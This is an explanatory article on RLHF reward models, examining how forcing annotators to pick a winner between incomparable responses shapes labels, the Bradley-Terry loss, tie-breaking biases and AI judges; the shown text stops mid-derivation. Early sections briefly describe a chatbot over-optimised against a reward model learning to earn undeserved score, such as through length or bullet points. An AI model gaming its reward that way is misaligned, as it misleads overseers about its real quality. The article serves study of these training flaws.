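# Forced choices between incomparable responses and their effects on reward model training

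## How pairwise labels train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages, but it is still the main way to teach style and other preferences that are hard to measure.

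The preferences usually come as comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. This only makes sense if one of the two is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that in some domains people could compare two examples more easily than they could score one, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning what people wanted.

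Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to renew a passport. Response A is short and correct but leaves out the fee, so the user has to look it up. Response B is longer and sets out every step in a bulleted list, but it gives the wrong fee, so the user may send the wrong amount. Some annotators will have a firm view about which is worse. Others will read both carefully and conclude that neither is better, because each fails in its own way. If the labelling software offers only "A" and "B", those annotators still have to name a winner, which is called a forced choice.

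### From a winner to a score

A reward model is typically a language model with a different last layer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from a version of GPT-3 with six billion parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

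The model scores each response separately, given the prompt. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. The margin is the difference between them:

m = r(A) − r(B)

To connect the margin to people's choices, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that A wins as the logistic function of the margin:

P(A wins) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

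A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a margin of 2 means about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) equates one point of reward with about 174 Elo points.

Training then adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices probable. For a pair that A won, the Bradley-Terry loss is

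loss = −log σ(m)

When the labeler prefers A and the margin m is 0, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the model already scores A two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if the model scores B two points higher. If the labeler prefers B, the sign of m flips. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point separately, and shifted the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged 0.

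The loss uses only the two scores and which response won, so it doesn't reflect why the annotator chose that response or how hard the choice was. If an annotator picks B on the passport pair without a real preference, the label is the same as for a pair in which B is excellent and A is gibberish.

In the last step, the chatbot writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point, because a chatbot optimised too hard against a reward model will learn to write responses that score higher than their quality warrants. Bai and colleagues observed this when they trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimised a chatbot against one and checked its responses with the other.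 The two models' scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one.

The size of a margin matters as well as its sign. If a reward model gives an extra half point for bullet points, the chatbot can earn it by using them on questions that have nothing to do with passports. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and lists a bias towards length among the known complications of RLHF.

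There is some evidence that score margins predict people's choices as the formula implies. Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by the difference in score and counted how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the counts followed the logistic curve very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. However, they had removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences from the dataset, so this check covers only pairs on which annotators reported a clear enough winner and provides little evidence about the passport pair.

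### What annotators can report

Labelling interfaces differ in what they let an annotator do with a pair like A and B.

| Interface | What an annotator who finds neither better can record |
| --- | --- |
| Binary choice | "A" or "B", with nothing to mark the choice as arbitrary |
| Strength scale without a midpoint | "A slightly better" or "B slightly better" |
| Scale with a tie | A tie, which may or may not distinguish equal quality from different flaws |
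| Any of these with a skip button | Nothing: the pair goes unlabelled |

The interface determines only what annotators can report. Developers decide how to use those reports, and they often discard distinctions that the interface let annotators make.

Christiano and colleagues gave their annotators the most freedom. They were not working with chatbots. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A choice became a target of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A tie became a target of one half for each. The full loss with a target t for the first clip is

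−t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of video clips. Each label set a target probability t that the first clip was better, and ties were given t = 1/2. With that target, the loss is lowest when the margin between the two clips' scores is 0, so ties taught the reward model to score the clips the same. The paper left pairs marked "can't tell" out of the training data.

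The paper describes those discarded pairs as incomparable, which is easy to misread. The instructions told contractors to click "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, for instance when a pendulum had swung off the side of the screen. Having trouble seeing or understanding a clip is different from seeing both responses clearly and finding that neither is better. A contractor who found neither better would have had to decide which button came closest.

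Some of the instructions also included explicit rules for close calls. For a one-legged hopping robot, annotators were told to judge clips first by movement to the right and, if two were roughly tied, to prefer the one in which the robot's centre was higher. The researchers chose this rule and wanted the robot to learn it. Annotators of chatbot responses may also share a rule for close calls, but the developer may not have chosen it or even know about it.

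Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward is. This caps the predicted probability of a win at 95%, whereas under the plain Bradley-Terry loss it can approach 100%.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Labelers could skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear, and the interface encouraged them to mark two responses as tied if their quality seemed similar. The researchers dropped these ties before training the reward model. This kept arbitrary winners out of the data, but it also meant that the model was not trained on labelers' judgements that two responses were equally good.

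Instructions can tell annotators how to judge a pair like the passport one, so they don't have to devise their own rule. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness, which would seem to favour B, although a wrong fee isn't very helpful either. For the final evaluations, they reversed the order. If two responses were similarly helpful but "untruthful or harmful in different ways", evaluation labelers were to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, and to mark a tie if that was unclear. Labelers on the same project could therefore prefer different passport answers, or mark a tie, depending on which instructions they were following.

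Anthropic's dataset comes closest to a forced choice that still lets workers mark a near-tie. Crowdworkers talked with a model and, at each turn, had to choose one of two candidate responses to continue the conversation. The buttons ran from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint. Bai and colleagues told workers who found the responses equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems, to click one of the small buttons near the middle, explaining that this would help to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour.

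It could do so because they excluded every comparison at the weakest strength. They treated the rest as wins of equal weight and included no ties. If the small buttons were the weakest level, as the instructions suggest, then clicking one effectively removed the pair from the training set. This depends on workers having followed the instruction. A worker who could not decide between the passport answers but marked a firm preference for "B" added an ordinary win for B to the training set.

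*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset that still uses a strength scale. It contains 40,476 comparisons, each rated by three to five annotators. The scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and has no zero. Annotators can instead answer "Neither response is valid", and one such answer removes the pair. They also justify each choice in a sentence or two.

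Individual annotators can't report a tie, so ties appear only when Wang and colleagues combine the answers. They keep the three annotations that agree most with one another, discard the pair if these three differ by more than two points, and round the average to a whole number. If two annotators choose 1 and the third chooses −1, the average rounds to 0. The researchers publish the tied pairs but don't train reward models on them.

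Removing outlier labels can create a false consensus, and adding annotators can make this worse. Suppose, as an idealised case, that every annotator finds a pair to be a toss-up and picks −1 or 1 at random. With three annotators, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the pair enters training with a winner. With five annotators, at least three must agree, so the three most similar labels are always unanimous and the pair always gets a winner.

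How often annotators hedge may also depend on who manages them. Preferences cluster near −2 and 2 in the general, science and coding parts of the dataset, which the contractor Scale AI handled, but near 0 in the multilingual part, which the company Translated handled. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the responses.

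A tie option is easier to justify when evaluating a finished model than when collecting training data, because an evaluation can count ties as another result, while training must either account for them in the loss or discard them. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports an evaluation in which three workers compared each pair of answers, with "Tie" as an option, and the majority decided. For training, Meta used a strength scale for Llama 2 and later discarded similar pairs for Llama 3, while other researchers have written losses that model ties directly.

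It is hard to tell from these projects how many forced winners end up in training. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. These rates are low enough that many pairs could lack a clear winner, but carelessness and real differences in taste also lower agreement.

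A reward model can go badly wrong on a pair that resembles the passport answers. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search, while the other was detailed and confident but contained subtle errors. The reward models strongly favoured the detailed response, although the researchers considered the honest one better. The researchers suspected this was partly because people had written these responses, while the training data came only from models. The test does not show that forced choices caused the error.

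When annotators must pick a winner between two incomparable responses, what the reward model learns depends on how they choose. If each annotator picks at random, both kinds of response win equally often across many such pairs, and the labels give the model no consistent preference to learn. If most annotators pick the longer response, or the one with bullet points, that kind of response keeps winning, and training teaches the model to score it higher, as if it were better.

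## Equal, incomparable and disputed pairs

A pair of responses can lack an agreed winner for three quite different reasons:

- In an equal pair, the two responses have the same quality, so a small improvement to either one would make it the winner.
- In an incomparable pair, neither response is better, and a small improvement to one still does not make it the winner.
- In a disputed pair, individual annotators have firm preferences, but opposite ones.

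A pair is decisive if one response is better by the standard the labels are meant to capture. A single annotator can judge a pair equal or incomparable, but a pair is disputed only if at least two annotators disagree about it.

Whether a pair is equal, incomparable or disputed depends on the standard used to judge it. In the passport example, A is more accurate and B is more complete. An annotator asked only about accuracy could easily choose A. The choice is difficult when the annotator has to judge overall helpfulness.

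### The small-improvement test

Philosophers tell equality from incomparability by making one option slightly better and comparing again. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa and illustrates it with two careers. Suppose that a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in philosophy. An extra $1,000 in salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one, as it would if the two had been equally good.

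For the passport pair, suppose that A contains a typo. Correct it and call the result A+. The annotator then answers three questions:

1. Is either of A and B better than the other? (No.)
2. Is A+ better than A? (Yes, slightly.)
3. Is A+ better than B?

If A and B are equal, the answer to question 3 must be yes, because anything better than A is also better than anything exactly as good as A. If the annotator still finds neither better, A and B were not equal. An annotator could plausibly say this here, since a typo has little bearing on whether a wrong fee is worse than a missing one. If two passport answers instead gave the same steps and the same correct fee in slightly different words, correcting a typo in one would probably lead the annotator to prefer it.

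The improvement has to be the right size. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) tests lemon sorbet against apple pie by adding a dollop of whipped cream to the pie. If the taster can't be sure that the cream makes a difference, Chang adds a second dollop and some cinnamon. For the passport answers, Question 2 checks whether annotators notice the corrected typo. If they don't, the developer should fix something more visible. An improvement can also be too large. Adding the correct fee to A would probably make it better than B, but that wouldn't show that the original answers were equal.

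The test also needs an interface that lets annotators answer "neither". Under a forced choice, some annotators who think neither answer is better might pick B only because A has a typo, then switch to A once the typo is corrected, which would make an incomparable pair look equal. Pooling annotators' answers can also make a pair look incomparable when every annotator has a clear preference. If half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, correcting a typo changes nobody's mind and the split stays even.

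A reward model cannot represent an incomparable pair exactly, because its scores are ordinary numbers. If r(A) = r(B) and r(A+) > r(A), then r(A+) > r(B), and more training data cannot change that. Chang raises a similar doubt about the utility functions that social scientists use to model preferences. The reward model's error is more serious when the margin is larger, but it can be minor. If fixing the typo in A to produce A+ adds 0.05 points, the model gives A+ about a 51% chance of beating B, which is close to even.

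An annotator who can't choose between the passport answers may be failing to see that one is better. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* describes a case where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She knows how both drinks taste and is the authority on which she likes more, so it is unclear what fact she could be missing. An annotator has no such authority over what would help another person, and may not know whether the passport office returns applications with the wrong payment. Chang's example of a hiring committee is closer to annotation. After studying two philosophers' work at length, the committee concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that its members have positive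 evidence for this conclusion, and do not merely lack evidence that one candidate is better. This is a reasonable defence of annotators who study a pair carefully, but not of those who skim.

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, defends another explanation: the word "better" is vague, so it can be neither true nor false that one thing is better than another. His argument relies on the principle that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports many counterexamples to this principle. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that people can settle a vague case by decree, as when they declare a borderline man bald, but declaring banking a better career than interior design leaves open which is better. A forced label also leaves that question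 open. This dispute matters less for labelling than the objection about ignorance does. More careful work could identify the better response if annotators are merely ignorant of it, but there is no better response to find if the comparison is vague or if, as Chang holds, the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

### Different opinions behind the same labels

Suppose a developer shows the passport pair to a large pool of annotators who can answer only "A" or "B", and later shows it to the same people again. An even split could arise in at least three ways. Each annotator might form an opinion on reading the pair that could as easily have gone the other way. The pool might contain two camps, one that considers a wrong fee worse and one that considers a missing fee worse. Or every annotator might find the pair incomparable, wish to abstain, and pick at random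 because the software requires an answer.

A unanimous vote is just as hard to interpret. If every annotator finds the responses incomparable and picks B because it is longer, the vote is unanimous even though no one prefers B. For comparison, the table also includes a pool of annotators who do prefer B.

| What the annotators think | Labels for A / B | Two annotators disagree | An annotator contradicts their own earlier label | Would abstain if allowed |
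| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsettled opinions | 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm, opposite camps | 50 / 50 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither is better; pick at random | 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Neither is better; pick the longer | 0 / 100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B is better | 0 / 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Showing annotators the same pair twice exposes the two camps, because members of each camp repeat their earlier choice. It doesn't separate people with unsettled opinions from people with no preference, since both groups contradict themselves half the time. It also doesn't expose a shared tie-breaker, such as always picking the longer response, because annotators who use one agree with each other and with their own earlier labels, as they would if one response were clearly better.

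### What forced labels can reveal

Real pools probably mix these groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how much a developer can learn about the mixture from the labels alone.

They assume that each annotator has a stable type, which might reflect values, taste or a particular reading of the instructions. On any pair, an annotator's real response is "A", "B" or "neither", with probabilities that depend on the type. Count these responses as +1, −1 and 0. Three quantities then describe the pool's view of a pair:

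- μ is the average direction of preference, or the mean of all the responses. It is +1 if everyone prefers A and −1 if everyone prefers B.
- τ is persistent disagreement. Each annotator has an average response, which they would approach if they judged the same pair afresh many times. τ is the variance of those averages across annotators.
- α is the share of responses that are "neither".

Under a forced choice, the annotator has to turn "neither" into a winner. Saravanan and colleagues first suppose that annotators do this with a fair coin. The probability that a label favours A is then

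P(label A) = (1 + μ) / 2

With enough labels, a developer can therefore estimate μ as precisely as they like. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so extra labels of the same kind reveal nothing more about them. The authors prove that the only restrictions are

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

and that every combination within these limits is possible.

If A wins 70% of the time, then μ = 0.4. This could happen because 70% of annotators firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, which gives τ = 0.84 and α = 0. It could also happen because 40% prefer A and the other 60% find neither response better and choose at random. Half of those random choices go to A, so A again wins 70% of the time, even though nobody prefers B.

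A more sophisticated reward model can't recover the difference between the pools, because the labels don't contain it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two pools produce the same forced labels, any test based only on those labels will misidentify at least one of the pools at least half the time. The difference matters because the pools call for different treatment. They suggest averaging out the noise when opinions are merely unsettled, personalising the chatbot when people persistently disagree, and asking for more information or abstaining when many judgements are "neither".

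### Asking twice and letting annotators abstain

Collecting a second label from the same person reveals τ. Compare how often two different annotators disagree with how often one annotator contradicts their own earlier label:

disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2

Suppose 30% of the pool firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B, and 40% find neither better and choose at random. Two annotators disagree half the time. When each annotator sees the pair again, only the 40% who choose at random can change their answer, and half of them do, so 20% of repeated labels conflict. The gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points, which gives τ = 0.6. The developer still wouldn't know α, because the figures would be the same if the 40% had unsettled opinions instead of no preference.

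With an abstain option, the developer can measure α directly, since 40% of the pool would use it. The developer can also measure μ, the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, which is zero in this case. But the developer can't tell whether the remaining 60% consistently prefer A or B, or would answer differently next time. The developer needs both repeated labels and an abstain option to measure all three quantities.

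A researcher can also know that people persistently disagree without knowing what each group wants. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis show that when each annotator provides only a limited amount of data, binary comparisons cannot identify annotators' differing preferences, even with infinitely many annotators, but rankings of three or more responses can.

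The fair coin is a generous assumption. If annotators share a tie-breaker, forced labels may not even give the right direction. Suppose 40% of the pool prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 60% find neither better and pick B because it is longer. B wins 60% of the labels, although everyone who has a preference prefers A. In an appendix, Saravanan and colleagues give the general formula:

average label = μ + cα

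The value c measures how the annotators break ties, from +1 if they always pick A to −1 if they always pick B. In this example, μ is 0.4, α is 0.6 and c is −1, so the average label is −0.2. A developer who sees only the −0.2 and doesn't know c can't recover μ. With an abstain option, the 60% would no longer have to pick B, and the developer could see that the real preference is for A.

Repeated labels also have a weakness, because the formula for τ assumes that an annotator who finds neither response better makes a new random choice each time. Annotators may instead remember their first answer and repeat it, or follow a private rule such as always picking the shorter response. If no annotator has a preference, but half always pick the longer response and half always pick the shorter one, the labels look exactly like those of two groups with firm opposing preferences. The formula then gives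 τ = 1 when the true value is 0. If a developer can add only one of repeated labels and an abstain option, the abstain option looks safer, provided that annotators are willing to use it.

An abstain button doesn't separate equal pairs from incomparable ones, even when annotators use it well. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a single button reveals only the combined share, while separate buttons for "tie" and "incomparable" would reveal each share, assuming annotators can tell the two apart. The small-improvement test requires less of them, because they only have to compare A+ with B and report whether they now see a winner.

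The only test of these results used synthetic data generated from the same assumptions as the proofs. The simulated pools had unsettled opinions, persistent disagreement or many "neither" judgements, and were matched so that their forced labels looked alike. A rule that used only forced labels did little better than chance at choosing the right treatment. Adding repeats identified the persistent disagreement, an abstain option identified the "neither" judgements, and only the two together reliably identified all three kinds of pool. The simulation confirms that the formulas work when annotators behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't test whether real annotators behave that way.

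It also used far more labels than developers normally collect. Each simulated pair had 512 forced labels, plus between 2 and 64 of each richer kind, whereas NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five annotators per pair. Diagnosing every pair in a real dataset this way would be impractical. Estimating an average over the whole dataset would take far fewer labels, because the formula for τ still holds when both disagreement rates are averaged over many pairs. Two annotators per pair would be enough if one of them labelled the pair twice without remembering the first answer.

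## How annotators choose when neither response is better

An annotator who finds neither passport answer better can pick at random or follow a rule, such as taking the longer one. Let q be the probability that an annotator picks the longer response in an incomparable pair. If q is 0.5, the choice favours neither the longer nor the shorter response. Annotators usually pick the longer response if q is 0.8 and the shorter one if q is 0.2. For the passport pair, where B is longer, the c in Saravanan and colleagues' formula equals 1 − 2q, so their fair coin corresponds to q = 0.5. Some theorems about forced labels also assume a fair coin.

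A q of 0.5 doesn't prove that annotators are choosing at random. If the software shuffles the order of the responses, annotators who always pick the one on the left will also produce a q of 0.5, because the longer response will be on the left half the time.

### Choosing between options of equal value

Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, tested the assumption that people choose at random between options they value equally. He asked people to match pairs of options in value and later made them choose between the matched options. He predicted that they would take the option that was better on the more important dimension, because that choice is easy to justify.

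In the first experiment, 41 students saw two baseball players described by batting average and home runs, with one number missing. They filled in the number that would make the players equally valuable. They did the same for two teams, described by how often each had beaten the first-place and last-place teams. Three weeks later they ranked four players and four teams, including the ones they had matched, and they ranked them again a week after that. If they had chosen at random between two matched options, about half would have reversed the order of the two in the second ranking.

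| | Favoured the more important statistic both times | Changed their order | Favoured the other statistic both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| Teams | 26 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected from coin flips | 10.25 | 20.5 | 10.25 |

A second experiment used ten kinds of pair and about 100 students. In one pair, students chose between a gift of $10 in cash with a large book of coupons and a gift of $20 with a smaller book. Across the ten pairs, students chose the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important 78% of the time, ranging from 64% for athletes to 88% for gifts. A week later, 80% of the students made the same choice again. However, the students rated the dimensions after first choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices. The choices between baseball players are better evidence because Slovic had identified batting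 average as the more important statistic beforehand, based on a pilot in which 12 of 14 people said it was.

People didn't all use the same rule. In the third experiment, 14 smokers drew curves through combinations of cigarettes and money that they found equally attractive. They then chose between points on the same curve, knowing they would receive one of their choices. Slovic excluded five whose curves depended heavily on the starting point. Of the other nine, five consistently took more money, one took more cigarettes and one favoured a particular combination. The last two showed no consistent preference, and one of them said he was choosing at random.

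The students may have matched the options badly. If they gave batting average too little weight when filling in the missing number, the player with the higher average really was better by their own standard. Slovic tried to rule this out by telling 11 colleagues to assume that two typists, one faster and one neater, were equally good overall. Ten chose the neater typist, including one who claimed to have "no particular bias one way or the other". He then interviewed six more people and corrected them whenever they denied that the typists were equal. Five still chose the neater one, and the sixth refused to choose and suggested flipping a coin.

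This removes the matching problem, but people may not fully accept that two options are equal when an experimenter asks them to assume it. Slovic also didn't apply the small-improvement test, so his pairs could have been equal or incomparable. Someone who thought neither player would be better at any number of home runs from 20 to 30 still had to write down one number.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic showed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012) that people give the more important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. This is known as the prominence effect. A follow-up, *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that it also appears when people rate how strongly they prefer one option, with ratings falling between choosing and matching. A scale from "slightly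 better" to "much better" may therefore do little to prevent the effect.

Forcing a choice may also change how people compare the options. Dhar (1997) argues that people are more inclined to put off a decision when the options are similarly attractive, and a forced choice prevents this. According to *Rejectable Choice Sets*, consumers who can decline every product pay more attention to each product as a whole and less to comparing attributes one by one. Being able to decline can affect what they choose even if they never do it. If annotators behave similarly, a forced choice would push them towards comparing individual attributes, and length and formatting are the easiest to compare.

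### What carries over to annotation

Slovic's results give good reason to expect systematic tie-breaking, but they don't imply that annotators will favour length. Suppose annotators behave like his students and consider accuracy more important than completeness. On the passport pair, 78% would pick A, the shorter response, so q would be 0.22. On a pair where the longer response is more accurate, q would be 0.78. Across a dataset containing both kinds of pair, q could average 0.5 even though most annotators were following a rule. Length would become the tie-breaker only if annotators valued it in itself, used it as a shortcut, or cared most about something that usually accompanies it, such as completeness.

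Guidelines can change which dimension annotators consider most important, as the reversed priorities in Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation instructions may have done. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) told annotators to judge the content of a response rather than its presentation, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) asked participants in its human studies to pay close attention to both content and formatting, so those who chose a response for its tidier list would have been following instructions.

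The *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* studies also required detailed justifications and warned annotators that careless ones would not be accepted. NVIDIA asks its annotators for written reasons too. This probably makes annotators read more carefully, but it may also make them less likely to choose at random, since they can't give that as a reason. If Slovic is right that people look for a choice they can defend, an annotator with no preference will pick the response that is easier to justify, for example by writing that it covers more steps.

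Annotation differs from Slovic's experiments in important ways. His students compared options with two numbers each, while chatbot responses can differ in dozens of ways. Annotators also work through long queues of pairs, for pay, and judge what would help somebody else. Fatigue could make their choices more random or more reliant on shortcuts. The choice experiments are therefore a reason to doubt that q is 0.5, but they can't be used to estimate it.

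### Evidence from annotators

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset that left out an "equally good" option to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. The annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of this gap came from slight preferences, which favoured the second response by 18.5% to 14.8%. Annotators chose the second response in about 56% of slight preferences and about 52% of stronger ones.

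One would expect that if some undecided annotators favoured the response they had read last, or if the second response was often slightly better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues raise both possibilities and point out that the second response also more often received the higher helpfulness score. Those scores don't show which explanation is right, because the annotators gave them while looking at both responses, so the order could have influenced the scores too.

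They also found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs where both had the same helpfulness score. They think this suggests that comparisons capture differences that scores miss. But some of these preferences could be due to chance. They combined the labels in the same way as in the later HelpSteer3-Preference, so annotators choosing at random would appear to have a consistent preference in a quarter of pairs with three annotators and in all pairs with five. It is hard to tell whether 45.5% differs from chance without knowing how many annotators judged each pair.

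Response position seems to matter little when annotators can report ties. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the responses swapped, and annotators were more than 90% consistent on average. They could choose a tie when they had no preference, so this doesn't show what they would do if they had to pick a winner.

Some annotators may have no rule at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels are "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding an opinion. They searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person rated a stock greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's ratings differed by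 at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportion doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

These ratings look much more random than the choices of Slovic's students do. The difference may come from the material. The students had a trade-off to resolve, as does an annotator comparing the passport answers, but people rating a stock greeting have little to base a rule on. If that explains the difference, equal pairs with no notable differences would produce more random labels than incomparable pairs.

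Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts in *PluriHarms* (2026). For this dataset, annotators in the United States rated the harmfulness of single prompts, so the figure doesn't concern forced choices between responses.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconstruct. It appears in the abstract and the main text, but the appendix gives only counts from a simulation with panels of five annotators. The majority changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. To get 18.6%, the total would have to be about 91 prompts using the first count alone, or about 150 using both counts together. Using both would include changes caused by keeping only the less consistent annotators.

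The abstract also says that filtering shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. However, the analysis reports 13.19 points as the gap in mean ratings between the more and less consistent halves. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half that.

The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. It could therefore wrongly classify someone as inconsistent for carefully separating mild prompts from severe ones within a theme. Even so, the less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, which is a reason to doubt that unstable judgements cancel out.

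No study appears to have directly measured q for people comparing chatbot responses. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used a related design, showing people pairs of model outputs in both orders and counting how often they preferred the shorter or longer one. But it sampled the pairs at random, without checking that neither output was better, so a preference for the longer output might have reflected its quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has a similar problem, because the structure or length it added to responses can also make them more useful.

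Existing datasets are a poor substitute for such an experiment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they typically contain the prompt, the responses and the preferred response, but don't reliably identify the annotator. Researchers therefore often can't check whether an annotator applies the same rule across comparisons.

A developer could easily measure q by letting annotators mark pairs as "neither is better", showing them those pairs again a few weeks later without that option, and counting how often they pick the longer response. About 200 independent labels would usually be enough to tell a q of 0.6 from a q of 0.5.

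### Do AI judges break ties more uniformly?

Developers also use language models to compare responses, and these AI judges seem more likely than people to pick a winner. In *PARIKSHA* comparisons where human annotators considered both responses hallucinated, the AI judge still picked one in 87% of cases, while people did so in 53%. However, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that AI judges always declared a tie between two identical answers when the instructions allowed it.

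Swapping the order of two responses shows whether position decided the verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports large differences between models. Among comparisons where the swap changed the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times in 794 of 908 cases and the first slot both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot both times in 83% of such cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 48%.

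A single AI judge can thus break ties far more consistently than a pool of people, but another judge may break them differently. Even the same model can favour different positions in different settings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the *first* response on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, though the second result could easily be chance. AI judges are also a poor guide to how people break ties, since *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that people and AI judges resolve ambiguity differently when they have to choose a single rating.

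Developers can guard against a preference for one slot by shuffling the responses, or by asking for a verdict in both orders and discarding the pairs where the verdict changes. Neither method corrects a judge that always picks the longer response, because it picks the same response in either order. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges favoured longer responses about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, AI judges favoured the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

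## What a forced label does to the gradient and the average margin

Training adjusts a reward model in small steps, and the gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each step. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on why an annotator chose a response, so a forced label has the same gradient as a firm preference.

### The push from one label

As before, m is r(A) − r(B). If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log σ(m). The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)σ(−m), so the chain rule gives

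d(−log σ(m))/dm = −σ(m)σ(−m) / σ(m) = −σ(−m)

Training moves the margin m against the derivative of the loss, so a label for A pushes m up with strength σ(−m). With a label for B, the derivative is σ(m), so m is pushed down with that strength. If the model scores the answers equally, either label pushes with strength 0.5. If it scores A one point higher, a label for A pushes m up with strength 0.27, while a label for B pushes it down with strength 0.73.

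Now suppose two annotators find the passport answers incomparable, and one picks A while the other picks B. The two derivatives add up to

σ(m) − σ(−m) = tanh(m/2)

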